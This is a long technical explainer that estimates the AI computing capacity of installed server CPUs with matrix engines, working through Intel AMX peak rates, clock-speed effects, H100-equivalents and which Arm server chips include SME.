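# How much AI computing capacity do installed server CPUs with matrix engines have?

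## What does it mean to add up the AI capacity of server processors?

A server is a computer that runs websites, databases, company software or cloud services, usually from a rack in a data centre. Its main chip, the central processing unit (CPU), executes programs of every kind. Most computing for artificial intelligence (AI) happens on other chips, called accelerators, which exist mainly for AI arithmetic. The best known are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. But some server CPUs now also include a matrix engine, a circuit in or beside a CPU core that multiplies small blocks of two matrices with one instruction. AI models need this operation more than any other. Since 2023 Intel has put a matrix engine called AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions) in the performance cores of its Xeon server CPUs. Arm has added an optional counterpart, SME (Scalable Matrix Extension),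 to the architecture that many other server chips use. Companies buy these CPUs for ordinary work, and the matrix engines come with them.

Counts of the world's AI computing power leave out server CPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how many dedicated accelerators the large chip designers have sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* restricts the count to flagship AI chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, which excludes even NVIDIA's gaming GPUs. By the start of 2026 the total had passed the equivalent of 15 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI counts chips because their number affects how much AI research, training and use is possible. If server CPUs hold a comparable amount of capacity, these counts miss a large part of the total, but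 if they hold one percent as much, most readers can safely ignore the CPUs. Nobody appears to have published a total for server CPUs, so it has to be calculated from its parts.

### Why AI arithmetic is matrix arithmetic

Training a neural network produces numbers called weights, which software stores in rectangular tables called matrices. To run the network, a computer turns the input, such as a sentence or an image, into more numbers and multiplies these by one matrix after another. To get each entry of a product, the computer multiplies the numbers in one row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in one column of the second, then adds up the results. If the first matrix has N rows and P columns and the second has P rows and M columns, the product has N × M entries. Each entry takes about P multiplications and P additions, so the whole product takes about 2 × N × P × M operations.

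That count treats one multiply-and-add as two operations, as manufacturers' ratings do. The unit is FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), or OP/s for integer operations. One TFLOP/s or TOP/s is a trillion operations per second.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, counts the operations in each part of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each layer has three matrix multiplications in its feed-forward block and four in its attention block that prepare and combine the data. Two more compare the tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads, with one another. For each token, the work in the feed-forward block grows with the square of the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. The work in the normalisation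 steps between the multiplications grows only in proportion to the width. Widths run to thousands, so a first estimate can leave normalisation out. The resulting rule of thumb is that running a model takes about two operations per weight for every token, and training takes about six. Running a model with 8 billion weights therefore takes about 16 billion operations per token.

*Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) profiled the training of one layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, on NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Matrix multiplications made up 99.80 percent of the operations but only 61 percent of the running time. The other operations took the remaining 39 percent because they do so little arithmetic on each number that most of their time is spent moving data. The timings are specific to the hardware and software of 2020, and Ivanov and colleagues made the layer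 1.30 times as fast by merging small steps and rearranging data in memory. The operation count is less dated because it follows from the model's architecture. A total of matrix-engine capacity therefore covers nearly all the arithmetic in such a model, but a smaller share of its running time.

### What a matrix engine adds to a CPU core

An ordinary core has scalar units, which handle one pair of numbers at a time, and vector units, which apply one instruction to a whole row of pairs. A matrix engine has an advantage over both because it reuses data. Each number in a matrix multiplication takes part in many products, so the arithmetic grows faster than the data. Doubling the sides of two square matrices produces four times as much data but eight times as much arithmetic.

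Multiplying even small blocks of numbers lets a core do far more arithmetic without a matching increase in the data it has to fetch. A vector instruction that works on two rows of 32 numbers reads 64 numbers and performs 32 multiply-and-adds, or half of one per number. Multiplying two 16-by-16 blocks takes 4,096 multiply-and-adds on 512 numbers, or eight per number.

GPUs had matrix engines before server CPUs did. NVIDIA calls its version tensor cores. Its preliminary figures for the H100 in the BF16 format are 120 TFLOP/s without tensor cores and 1,000 TFLOP/s with them.

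BF16 (bfloat16) is a 16-bit floating-point format. It has 8 exponent bits, as many as the standard 32-bit format, but only 7 bits for the digits, so it covers a very wide range of magnitudes to two or three significant figures. INT8 is an 8-bit integer format with 256 possible values. Programs that use it store scale factors to map those values back onto the range of the original weights, and each weight takes up half the memory it would in BF16. Epoch AI notes that accelerators' peak rates usually double when the width of the format halves. The server fleet therefore has separate BF16 and INT8 totals, and adding them together would count every engine twice, because the same circuits do both kinds of calculation.

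### From one core to a total

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per second it would perform if its matrix engines were busy in every clock cycle. For a whole fleet the calculation is:

*total peak = sum over processor types of (sockets in service × cores per socket × operations per cycle per core × clock rate)*

A socket here is one CPU package, and a server usually has one or two. The same kind of multiplication reproduces GPU ratings. *peak FLOPS*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, calculates 989 TFLOP/s for the H100 by multiplying its 528 tensor cores by 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle and a clock speed of 1.83 GHz. A Xeon core with AMX also performs 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle, so a socket with 50 such cores at 2 GHz would peak at 102 TFLOP/s. The H100's peak is higher mostly because it has more tensor cores than the Xeon has cores.

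Manufacturers publish each model's core count and, for the main designs, its operations per cycle, so these figures carry little error for any single model. Classifying the models is more error-prone. Intel also sells Xeons with efficiency cores, which lack AMX, and each one mistakenly counted as a performance-core chip adds a full socket of capacity that does not exist.

Clock rates are also public, but each chip has several, and which one belongs in the formula is debatable. A core running matrix work at full load draws more power and may have to slow down. *peak FLOPS* gives an example from supercomputing, where vendors choose the clock used to calculate a system's official peak. NVIDIA's A100 GPU has a peak clock of 1,410 MHz. NVIDIA formerly used 1,305 MHz, the speed the chip could hold at its power limit during the standard benchmark, while HPE/Cray used the base clock of 1,095 MHz.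 Using the peak clock instead of the base clock raises the chip's calculated peak performance by 29 percent.

The number of sockets in service is the least certain term, because nobody publishes it. An estimate must start from shipments, subtract retirements and unsold stock, and divide the rest among processor types with very different core counts. Even for accelerators, where financial reporting is much more detailed, most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

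Because the formula multiplies its terms, their errors multiply too. Suppose the socket count could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the average core count by 1.25 and the clock by 1.2. If all three are off in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 2.25. If the errors are independent, the typical combined error is closer to a factor of 1.6, mostly from the socket count. Better benchmarks of individual chips would do little to narrow this range.

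Hilbert and López (2011) did a similar sum in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, multiplying the number of installed devices of each kind by their performance. They added up devices from successive years, using the performance of each year's devices, and interpolated where statistics were missing. They estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58 percent a year. The formula for server CPUs has the same structure, with sockets in place of devices, but it needs a different unit. One matrix instruction can set off thousands of multiplications, so counting instructions would miss nearly everything that a matrix engine contributes.

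### The H100 as a yardstick

A million of the 50-core Xeons in the example would peak at about 10^20 operations per second. Totals this large are hard to picture, so analysts compare them with a familiar chip. The number of H100-equivalents is the total computing capacity divided by that of one NVIDIA H100 at the same precision. At peak BF16 rates, the million Xeons come to roughly 104,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and it bases its conversion only on 8-bit rates. By that measure, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

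The divisor depends on whether the H100's rate is for sparse or dense matrices. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 TOP/s for INT8 on the H100 SXM, the full-power version of the chip. The asterisk beside both formats means "with sparsity", as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains. The rates for ordinary, dense matrices are half as high.

| H100 SXM, peak rate | Dense matrices | With sparsity |
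|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 989 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |
| INT8 | 1,979 TOP/s | 3,958 TOP/s |

NVIDIA's sparse ratings apply to matrices in which two of every four values are zero. The chip skips the zeros and finishes in half the time, so NVIDIA doubles the rating, even though the hardware performs no more arithmetic per second. Most models do not have this pattern unless a developer prunes them to fit it. Intel's AMX ratings do not assume sparsity, so dividing a dense CPU total by a sparse H100 rating would halve the CPUs' apparent share. This mistake is easy to make because 1,979 is both the H100's sparse BF16 rating and its dense INT8 rating.

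Two sets of hardware with the same number of H100-equivalents may not be equally useful, even if the divisor is right. Epoch AI describes its measure as an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. In November 2026, it published an Inference Performance Index, which compares hardware for running models on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

### Four meanings of capacity

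*Shipped capacity* is the combined peak rate of all chips sold. Epoch AI counts accelerators in roughly this way. It aims to include all chips that have been delivered and are ready for installation, even if some are not yet running. It does not explicitly subtract retired chips, reasoning that sales have grown too fast for old chips to matter much. *Installed capacity* is the combined peak rate of the chips in service on a given date, which is what the formula calculates.

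*Sustained capacity* is the rate that real programs achieve, and how far it falls below the peak depends heavily on the program. H100s can usually reach 80 to 85 percent of their claimed peak, according to How To Scale Your Model. Whole training runs have done much worse. Ivanov and colleagues cited 30 percent for Megatron, NVIDIA's optimised software for training large language models, on the GPUs of its day. The *capacity someone could use for AI* is smaller still, because the servers already have other work to do, some models will not fit in their memory, and a job that spans many machines depends on the network between them.

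*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) uses an example from internet access to show how much such quantities can differ. Four people subscribe to connections of 1, 2, 3 and 4 megabits per second, for an installed capacity of 10 megabits per second. Weighted by the hours the subscribers say they spend online, the average is 0.5, and the data actually transferred comes to 0.3.

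Hilbert and López estimated that 6 to 9 percent of the installed capacity of general-purpose computers was in use, counting every hour in which people used a machine, however lightly it ran. Servers were in use about a third of the time, so in 2007 they made up 3 percent of installed capacity but 11 percent of the capacity in use. These percentages are too old to use for scaling down the capacity of today's servers. They also don't quite measure the capacity available for AI work, because they exclude the hours when a server is unused and would have the most room for it.

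## How fast is one Intel Xeon with AMX?

A large Intel Xeon with AMX has a BF16 peak of a little over 100 TFLOP/s, about an eighth of an H100's. Most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from the chip's clock speed.

### How AMX multiplies two blocks of numbers

Instructions work on registers, which are small stores of data inside a core. An ordinary register holds one number, and a vector register holds a row of them. AMX gives each core eight tile registers, each of which holds a block of up to 16 rows by 64 bytes, or 1,024 bytes. A 64-byte row holds 32 BF16 or 64 INT8 numbers. The tile matrix multiply unit (TMUL) does the arithmetic. According to WikiChip Fuse's *The x86 Advanced Matrix Extension (AMX) Brings Matrix Operations*, it is a grid of circuits that multiply pairs of numbers and add the products to running totals.

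Omori (2025), in *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)*, sets out the instructions in order. For two BF16 matrices, they work like this:

1. The program sets how many rows and bytes each tile will use. This takes about 200 cycles, so programs reuse the same setting for as long as they can.
2. It loads a block of 16 rows and 32 columns from the first matrix into one tile, and a block of 32 rows and 16 columns from the second matrix into another.
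3. A single instruction multiplies the two blocks and adds the result to a third tile, which holds 16 × 16 running totals.
4. The program moves on to the next pair of blocks and repeats the load and the multiplication, leaving the totals where they are.
5. Once it has worked through the whole length of the rows and columns, it stores the third tile in memory.

AMX keeps running totals as 32-bit numbers, although the inputs have only 16 or 8 bits. The extra bits keep rounding errors small and leave room for large sums. A 16 × 16 block of totals exactly fills one tile.

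The block from the second matrix has 32 rows, but a tile has only 16, so software rearranges the matrix beforehand to put two BF16 values from the same column side by side. The block then has 16 rows of 16 pairs. For INT8, software groups the values in fours. Peak rates do not include the time this rearrangement takes.

Software also has to keep the TMUL supplied with work. According to Intel's optimisation manual, as quoted by Omori, the unit can start a new multiplication every 16 cycles, but each result takes 52 cycles. If every multiplication added to the same tile, each would have to wait for the one before it, and the core would reach less than a third of its peak. Programs avoid this by working on several result tiles in turn. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (Cui and Liu, 2026) uses four tiles for results, two for blocks of the first matrix and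 two for blocks of the second, which takes up all eight.

Their arrangement also reduces loading, because each loaded block is used in two multiplications. A core can start a tile load at most once every 8 cycles, so four loads take at least 32 cycles, while the four multiplications that use the loaded blocks take 64. Loading can therefore keep ahead of the arithmetic if the data is already in a cache close to the core.

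### From one instruction to operations per cycle

One BF16 tile multiplication computes 16 × 16 totals and adds 32 products to each, which makes 8,192 multiply-and-adds. With each counted as two operations, the rate per core is:

*BF16: 2 × 16 × 16 × 32 operations ÷ 16 cycles = 1,024 operations per cycle*

An INT8 tile has 64 values in each row instead of 32, and the instruction still takes 16 cycles:

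*INT8: 2 × 16 × 16 × 64 operations ÷ 16 cycles = 2,048 operations per cycle*

Intel's *Performance Index* (2026), which documents the company's performance claims, gives the same two numbers. *A Flexible Instruction Set Architecture for Efficient GEMMs* (de Limas Santana, Armejach Sanosa et al., 2025) lists a peak of 2,150 billion BF16 operations per second for one Xeon core locked at 2.1 GHz, which is also 1,024 per cycle.

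Without AMX, the same core would do this work on its vector units. Intel gives their rates as 256 INT8 operations and 64 floating-point operations per cycle. The *Performance Index* lists the 64 beside AMX's 1,024 BF16 operations without naming its format, but an Intel solution brief labels it as FP32, the standard 32-bit floating-point format, and de Limas Santana and colleagues also treat it as FP32. The core's calculated FP32 rate is also 64, because a 512-bit vector register holds 16 FP32 numbers, the core has two vector units, and a multiply-and-add counts as two operations (16 × 2 × 2 = 64).

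Intel's claimed 16-fold gain is therefore for 16-bit arithmetic on AMX over 32-bit arithmetic on the vector units, and some of it comes from the smaller format. Sapphire Rapids, the first Xeon generation with AMX, also has vector instructions for BF16, and a program that already used those would probably gain less than 16-fold from AMX.

For INT8, AMX and the vector units can be compared directly, and AMX's theoretical gain is eightfold. In Intel's test on a pre-production Sapphire Rapids system, AMX ran a small matrix multiplication about 7.8 times as fast as the vector units did. The conditions were favourable, because each input matrix took up only 16 kilobytes and Intel rearranged the second one before it started timing.

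### A worked example

The Xeon Platinum 8480+ is a Sapphire Rapids chip with 56 cores. Supermicro's *CPU Information*, a server maker's list of models, gives it a base clock of 2.0 GHz. Its peaks at that clock are:

*BF16: 56 cores × 1,024 operations × 2.0 billion cycles per second = 115 TFLOP/s*

*INT8: 56 cores × 2,048 operations × 2.0 billion cycles per second = 229 TOP/s*

One of these Xeons has a peak of 0.116 H100-equivalents in both formats, based on the H100's dense ratings. A server with two has a little under a quarter of an H100's peak speed. Real programs run slower than the peak, and *DualPace* (2026) cites a measurement of only 20 TFLOP/s on Sapphire Rapids.

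The result depends a good deal on the clock speed, so that is the first thing to check when two published peaks for the same Xeon disagree. Supermicro also lists 3.0 GHz as the speed the 8480+ can reach with all cores active and 3.8 GHz as its maximum. Omori uses 3.4 GHz for the same model and gets 195 TFLOP/s, or 0.2 H100-equivalents, which is 70 percent more than at the base clock.

### Peaks across three generations

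Three generations of Xeon have AMX so far: Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. The peaks below use ordinary base clocks where they are published.

| Generation | Cores | Clock | BF16 peak | INT8 peak | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapphire Rapids | 12 | 2.0 GHz | 25 TFLOP/s | 49 TOP/s | 0.025 |
| Sapphire Rapids | 40 | 2.0 GHz | 82 TFLOP/s | 164 TOP/s | 0.083 |
| Sapphire Rapids | 56 | 2.0 GHz | 115 TFLOP/s | 229 TOP/s | 0.116 |
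| Emerald Rapids | 16 | 2.0 GHz (assumed) | 33 TFLOP/s | 66 TOP/s | 0.033 |
| Emerald Rapids | 32 | 2.0 GHz (assumed) | 66 TFLOP/s | 131 TOP/s | 0.066 |
| Emerald Rapids | 64 | 2.0 GHz (assumed) | 131 TFLOP/s | 262 TOP/s | 0.133 |
| Granite Rapids (workstation) | 12 | 2.7 GHz | 33 TFLOP/s | 66 TOP/s | 0.034 |
| Granite Rapids (workstation) | 48 | 2.4 GHz | 118 TFLOP/s | 236 TOP/s | 0.119 |
| Granite Rapids (workstation) | 86 | 2.0 GHz | 176 TFLOP/s | 352 TOP/s | 0.178 |
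| Granite Rapids (server) | 128 | 2.0 GHz (assumed) | 262 TFLOP/s | 524 TOP/s | 0.265 |

The figures for the 12-core Sapphire Rapids chip come from Thinkmate, a server vendor. A few Sapphire Rapids chips have slightly more cores than the 8480+, up to 60 according to Intel's *4th gen xeon scalable processors sales deck*. CRN's *5 Big Points About 5th-Gen Intel Xeon CPUs* gives a maximum of 64 cores for Emerald Rapids. The assumed clock of 2.0 GHz is probably too low for the smaller Emerald Rapids chips, because Intel usually clocks chips with fewer cores higher.

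Most of the Granite Rapids clocks come from heise online's *Xeon 600*, a report on workstation processors that Intel makes from its server chips. These processors cannot go into ordinary server boards, so here they stand in for server models of similar size. The last row shows Intel's largest Granite Rapids server chip, the Xeon 6980P, at the same 2.0 GHz as the 86-core workstation model.

*Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) gives an INT8 figure of 784 TOP/s for Granite Rapids, which allows a rough check on that row. With 128 cores each doing 2,048 operations per cycle, reaching that figure would take a clock of 2.99 GHz. The figure is therefore consistent with an unchanged AMX rate per core if the clock is about 50 percent higher than the one in the table.

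A chip's peak rises more slowly than its core count. The 86-core workstation chip has about seven times as many cores as the 12-core model but only 5.3 times the peak, because its base clock is lower. The biggest chip in the table still has more than ten times the capacity of the smallest, so a count of sockets is of little use for estimating capacity unless it is broken down by core count.

### Why the clock is uncertain

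A Xeon has a base clock and a range of higher "turbo" clocks. Intel lists the number of active cores, current, power consumption and temperature among the factors that limit turbo. Matrix work raises several of these at once because it keeps a large array of circuits busy in every core.

Xeons slowed down under heavy arithmetic long before AMX. *Mechanism to Mitigate AVX-Induced Frequency Reduction* (2019) gives the limits for one earlier model, the Xeon Gold 6130. With all cores active, it could run most instructions at 2.8 GHz, but only 1.9 GHz when multiplying 512-bit vectors. The chip slowed down only when such instructions were frequent, and then waited about two milliseconds before speeding up again. The lower frequency also slowed everything else running on the core.

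AMX has clock limits of its own. In a briefing on its Sapphire Rapids workstation chips, Intel (2023) listed a new setting that lowers the clock for AMX, next to the existing ones for AVX2 and AVX-512, Intel's 256-bit and 512-bit vector instructions. Actual AMX clocks are available for the 86-core Xeon 698X, the largest of the Granite Rapids workstation chips. KitGuru's *Intel's new Xeon 600 processors confirmed to clock up to 4.9GHz* reports them from Intel's documentation:

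| Type of work on the Xeon 698X | Base clock | Turbo, all cores active | Turbo, one core active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 2.0 GHz | 3.0 GHz | 4.8 GHz |
| AVX2 | 1.7 GHz | 2.9 GHz | 4.4 GHz |
| AVX-512 | 1.3 GHz | 2.5 GHz | 4.2 GHz |
| AMX | 1.1 GHz | 2.0 GHz | 4.2 GHz |

With every core doing matrix work, this chip should run between its AMX base clock of 1.1 GHz and its AMX turbo of 2.0 GHz. That puts its BF16 peak between 97 and 176 TFLOP/s, or 0.10 to 0.18 H100-equivalents. The advertised all-core turbo of 3.0 GHz would give 264 TFLOP/s, 50 percent more than the chip can reach at its AMX turbo.

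The table also shows that scaling up a single-core test overstates the speed of a whole chip. One core running alone can run AMX at 4.2 GHz, for a peak of 4.3 TFLOP/s. Multiplying that by 86 cores gives 370 TFLOP/s, more than twice what the full chip can do.

The ordinary base clock of the 698X happens to equal its all-core AMX turbo clock. If other Xeons behave the same way, peaks calculated from ordinary base clocks, as in the table of generations, are at the top of the realistic range. The 8480+ has the same ordinary base and all-core turbo clocks as the 698X. If AMX slowed it by the same proportions, its BF16 peak would be 63 to 115 TFLOP/s.

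The proportions may not carry over to server chips. Both models have a power limit of 350 watts, which leaves the 8480+ about 6.3 watts for each of its 56 cores and the 698X about 4.1 watts for each of its 86. But Intel makes the 8480+ with an older process, so its cores need more power for the same speed.

A measurement on a closely related server chip suggests that the low end of the range may be too pessimistic. *Microarchitectural comparison and in-core modeling of state-of-the-art CPUs* (2024) tested the 52-core Xeon 8470, which also has a base clock of 2.0 GHz. The chip reached 3.49 TFLOP/s on 64-bit vector arithmetic, compared with a theoretical 6.32 TFLOP/s if all cores ran at the maximum turbo of 3.8 GHz. The measured speed implies a clock of about 2.1 GHz if the vector units were busy in every cycle, or higher if they were sometimes idle. The test used AVX-512, and AMX may slow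 the chip further, but 2.0 GHz looks like a reasonable working value for large Sapphire Rapids chips.

Omori's benchmark shows a much larger loss when many cores work together. AMX was 11.7 times as fast as AVX-512 on one core but only twice as fast on 112 cores. Omori suspects that clock speed and software quality both contributed. If the 698X is representative, clock speed can explain only a small part of the loss. Its all-core turbo is 2.0 GHz for AMX and 2.5 GHz for AVX-512, which would cut AMX's advantage by a fifth. Most of the loss must have come from something else, such as the software or the supply of data from memory.

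### Which Xeons lack AMX

Xeons before Sapphire Rapids lack AMX. The last generations without it were Cascade Lake, Cooper Lake and Ice Lake. WikiChip Fuse's comparison shows that all three can speed up INT8 on their vector units, and Cooper Lake can also speed up BF16. Software written for AMX may still run on chips without it, with no warning. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an Ice Lake cloud server that ran a model in FP32 even though BF16 was requested.

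These older chips can still do AI work, but a total for matrix engines excludes their capacity. Intel's brief lists a 40-core Ice Lake Xeon at 2.3 GHz. Its vector units can do 256 INT8 operations per core per cycle, for a peak of about 24 TOP/s, roughly a tenth of the 8480+'s peak with AMX.

Newer chips are easier to misclassify, because Intel sells Xeons with and without AMX under nearly the same name. Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, code-named Granite Rapids, have AMX. Those with efficiency cores, code-named Sierra Forest, lack it, as does their successor, the Xeon 6+, which Intel scheduled for launch on 1 June 2026. *Data Center Business Strategy*, a presentation by Kechichian, the head of Intel's data centre group, lists AMX and AVX-512 for the Xeon 6 with performance cores, but only AVX2 with INT8 support for the Xeon 6+. The Xeon 6300 series, a low-end line with four to eight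 cores, also lacks AMX.

The Xeon 6+ has no matrix-engine capacity because its efficiency cores lack AMX. It could cause the largest errors because it has up to 288 cores. Assuming that each core had AMX would give a BF16 peak of 649 TFLOP/s at the chip's 2.2 GHz base clock, or two thirds of an H100's. Intel's total core shipments are therefore a bad basis for an estimate, and will become a worse one as efficiency-core chips make up more of them.

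### From Granite Rapids to Diamond Rapids

Intel announced that Granite Rapids adds a third AMX input format, FP16, which is a 16-bit floating-point format with more precision than BF16 but a much narrower range. FP16 may not work on every Granite Rapids model. On heise online's test server, Linux listed only the BF16 and INT8 versions of AMX, and Intel had not yet answered a question about this.

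FP16 should make no difference to the total. An FP16 value takes up as much room in a tile as a BF16 value, and Omori's table tentatively gives the FP16 instruction the same 16 cycles. A core can multiply in only one of the two formats at a time, so their speeds can't be added together.

Diamond Rapids, the next generation with AMX, is due in 2027. In a presentation, Kechichian promised 50 percent more cores and twice the memory bandwidth, but gave no AMX rate or clock. If the core increase is relative to the 128-core Granite Rapids chip, the largest model would have 192 cores. At an unchanged 1,024 operations per cycle per core and 2.0 GHz, its BF16 peak would be 393 TFLOP/s, or about 0.4 H100-equivalents.

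Omori's list of Diamond Rapids instructions includes matrix multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and in TF32, a shortened form of FP32. FP8 values are the same size as INT8 values, so a core could perform 2,048 FP8 operations per cycle if the FP8 instruction takes 16 cycles, as the INT8 one does.

Diamond Rapids is also due to get instructions that move data directly from tile registers to vector registers. As de Limas Santana and colleagues point out, the two cannot exchange data directly on current chips. A program must therefore write a result to memory and read it back before scaling or converting it. Intel's *architecture instruction set extensions programming reference* lists one new instruction that converts 32-bit results to BF16 as it moves them. These instructions would not change the peak rate but could help programs get closer to it.

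## Which Arm and other server processors have a matrix engine?

Few server processors besides Intel's have a matrix engine. The Arm chips that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA design for data centres appear to have none, and do matrix arithmetic on their vector units. Two Chinese designs have Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension (SME): newer versions of Huawei's Kunpeng 920, and the LX2, which runs the world's top-ranked supercomputer. IBM's Power processors also have a matrix engine. The large Western Arm fleet therefore adds nothing to the total capacity of matrix engines, though it would add a good deal to a total that included vector units.

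### How SME multiplies matrices

The companies that build Arm chips choose whether to include SME, which Arm introduced with version 9.2 of the architecture, Armv9.2-A.

SME builds up a matrix product from outer products. The outer product of a column and a row is a table of every number in the column times every number in the row. Take a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and multiply it by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8):

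1. The first column of the first matrix is (1, 3), and the first row of the second is (5, 6). Their outer product has rows (5, 6) and (15, 18).
2. The second column is (2, 4), and the second row is (7, 8). Their outer product has rows (14, 16) and (28, 32).
3. Adding the two tables gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which is the finished product.

The usual method, row times column, finishes one entry of the result before starting the next. *Arm Scalable Matrix Extension* (Martinot, 2025), a presentation from Arm, shows that outer products update every entry at each step. They also reuse data heavily, because a column and a row of 16 numbers each are enough for 256 multiplications.

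An SME instruction computes the outer product of two vector registers and adds it to running totals in a two-dimensional array called ZA. With 512-bit vectors, ZA has 64 rows of 64 bytes, enough for four 16 × 16 blocks of 32-bit totals. A program can load two vectors from each matrix and compute four outer products, one for each block. It then uses each loaded vector twice, much as Cui and Liu's AMX arrangement uses each loaded tile twice.

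Programs have to switch into a "streaming mode" to use SME. Martinot notes that vectors in this mode can differ in length from the core's ordinary vectors, so a chip's advertised vector width doesn't reliably indicate the size of its matrix engine.

### How vector length sets the peak rate

AMX has the same tile size on every Xeon so far, but Arm lets the chip designer choose the size of an SME unit. The vector length can range from 128 to 2,048 bits. The rate of matrix multiplication grows with the square of that length, because a longer vector adds both rows and columns to the outer product.

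Each running total takes up 32 bits, so the block of totals has (vector bits ÷ 32) rows and the same number of columns. Two BF16 values fit in 32 bits, and one BF16 instruction adds up two outer products. Four INT8 values fit in the same space, and an INT8 instruction adds up four. If a unit starts one instruction per cycle, and each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, its rate is:

*operations per cycle = 2 × (vector bits ÷ 32)² × k, where k is 2 for BF16 and 4 for INT8*

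| Vector length | Block of totals | BF16 operations per cycle | INT8 operations per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 4 × 4 | 64 | 128 |
| 256 bits | 8 × 8 | 256 | 512 |
| 512 bits | 16 × 16 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 1,024 bits | 32 × 32 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| 2,048 bits | 64 × 64 | 16,384 | 32,768 |

With 512-bit vectors, SME has the same rates as AMX. One AMX instruction does as much BF16 arithmetic as 16 SME instructions of this size, but it takes 16 cycles.

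The formula gives the maximum rate for a unit that starts one outer product per cycle. Some chips need two cycles for certain formats, which halves the rate. Future chips could also have doubled ratings for sparse matrices, as NVIDIA's do, because Armv9.6, a 2024 addition to the architecture, includes instructions for the same pattern of zeros that NVIDIA uses.

### When several cores share one unit

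Multiplying the rate by the number of cores works for AMX because each core in a Xeon with AMX has its own unit. With SME, a group of cores can instead share a unit and take turns using it. According to Martinot, a shared unit favours programs that run on one or a few cores, while a unit in each core favours programs that use many. A shared unit can also run at a different clock speed from the cores.

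The cores in Apple's M4, the first publicly available chip with SME, share matrix units. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LOw-cOst yet High-Performant Sparse Matrix-Matrix Multiplication on Arm SME Architectures*, give an FP16 peak of 8.3 TFLOP/s for the 12-core M4 Pro. Its SME vectors are 512 bits long, so one unit at the formula's rate would do 1,024 FP16 operations per cycle. The published peak is therefore consistent with two units running at about 4 GHz. Assuming one unit per core would give 50 TFLOP/s, six times the published peak.

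The same table gives 33.3 TOP/s for INT8, which is twice what the formula gives for two such units. Either the units process INT8 faster than the formula implies, or the figure is too high.

Sharing also affects real programs. Lei and colleagues found that sending every thread to the SME units often slowed light or irregular work, because the threads competed for those units while the cores' own vector units sat idle.

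The M4 is not a server chip, but the same problem could arise in a count of servers. Software needs no changes to run on a shared unit, so a list of features can show SME for every core even if there are far fewer units than cores. Calculating peak throughput reliably requires knowing the number of units, their vector length, their clock speed and how many cycles each outer product takes.

### Which Arm server chips have SME

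SME arrived with Armv9.2, so chips built to earlier versions of the architecture lack it. These include chips that use the Neoverse N2 and V2, two of Arm's own server core designs. GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, lists SVE2 (the current form of Arm's scalable vector instructions), BF16 support and 8-bit matrix instructions among the N2's features, but not SME.

For chips based on Armv9.2 or later, the version only shows that SME is possible.

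| Processor | Core design | Architecture | SME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Graviton4 | Neoverse V2 | Armv9.0 | No |
| Google Axion, first models | Neoverse V2 | Armv9.0 | No |
| NVIDIA Grace | Neoverse V2 | Armv9.0 | No |
| Microsoft Cobalt 100 | Neoverse N2 | Armv9.0 | No |
| AmpereOne | Ampere's own | Armv8.6 | No |
| AWS Graviton5 | Neoverse V3 | Armv9.2 | Apparently not |
| Microsoft Cobalt 200 | Neoverse V3 | Armv9.2 | Apparently not |
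| Arm AGI CPU | Neoverse V3 | Armv9.2 | Apparently not |
| Google Axion, N4A servers | Neoverse N3 | Armv9.2 | Apparently not |
| NVIDIA Vera | NVIDIA's own | Armv9.2 | Apparently not |
| Fujitsu Monaka (due 2027) | Fujitsu's own | Armv9.3 | Apparently not |
| Huawei Kunpeng 920, 2019 models | Huawei's own | Armv8.2 | No |
| Huawei Kunpeng 920, newer models | Huawei's own | Unclear | Yes |
| LX2 | Custom | Armv9.2 | Yes |

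Neoverse V3 is the most important uncertain case because Amazon, Microsoft and Arm itself all use it. Public descriptions list four 128-bit SVE2 units and no SME. A large matrix engine would be hard to overlook. If every core had a 512-bit unit, a 192-core Graviton5 would peak at about 590 TFLOP/s in BF16 at 3 GHz, or 0.6 H100-equivalents, and Amazon would have good reason to advertise it. A 128-bit unit could more plausibly have gone unadvertised, but it would do only 64 BF16 operations per cycle, probably half of what the core's vector units can already do.

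NVIDIA has less reason than most CPU makers to put a matrix engine in a CPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* describes Vera's vector engine, which supports SVE, and explains that a complete NVIDIA system would run heavy vector work on a Rubin GPU instead.

Phoronix's *Fujitsu Monaka CPU Target Added To GCC 15 Compiler* reproduces the feature list that Fujitsu added to GCC for Monaka, which includes FP8 and several SVE2 options but not SME. GCC could already compile SME code by then, so the omission is probably deliberate. Servers with Monaka are not due until 2027, so they do not affect the present total.

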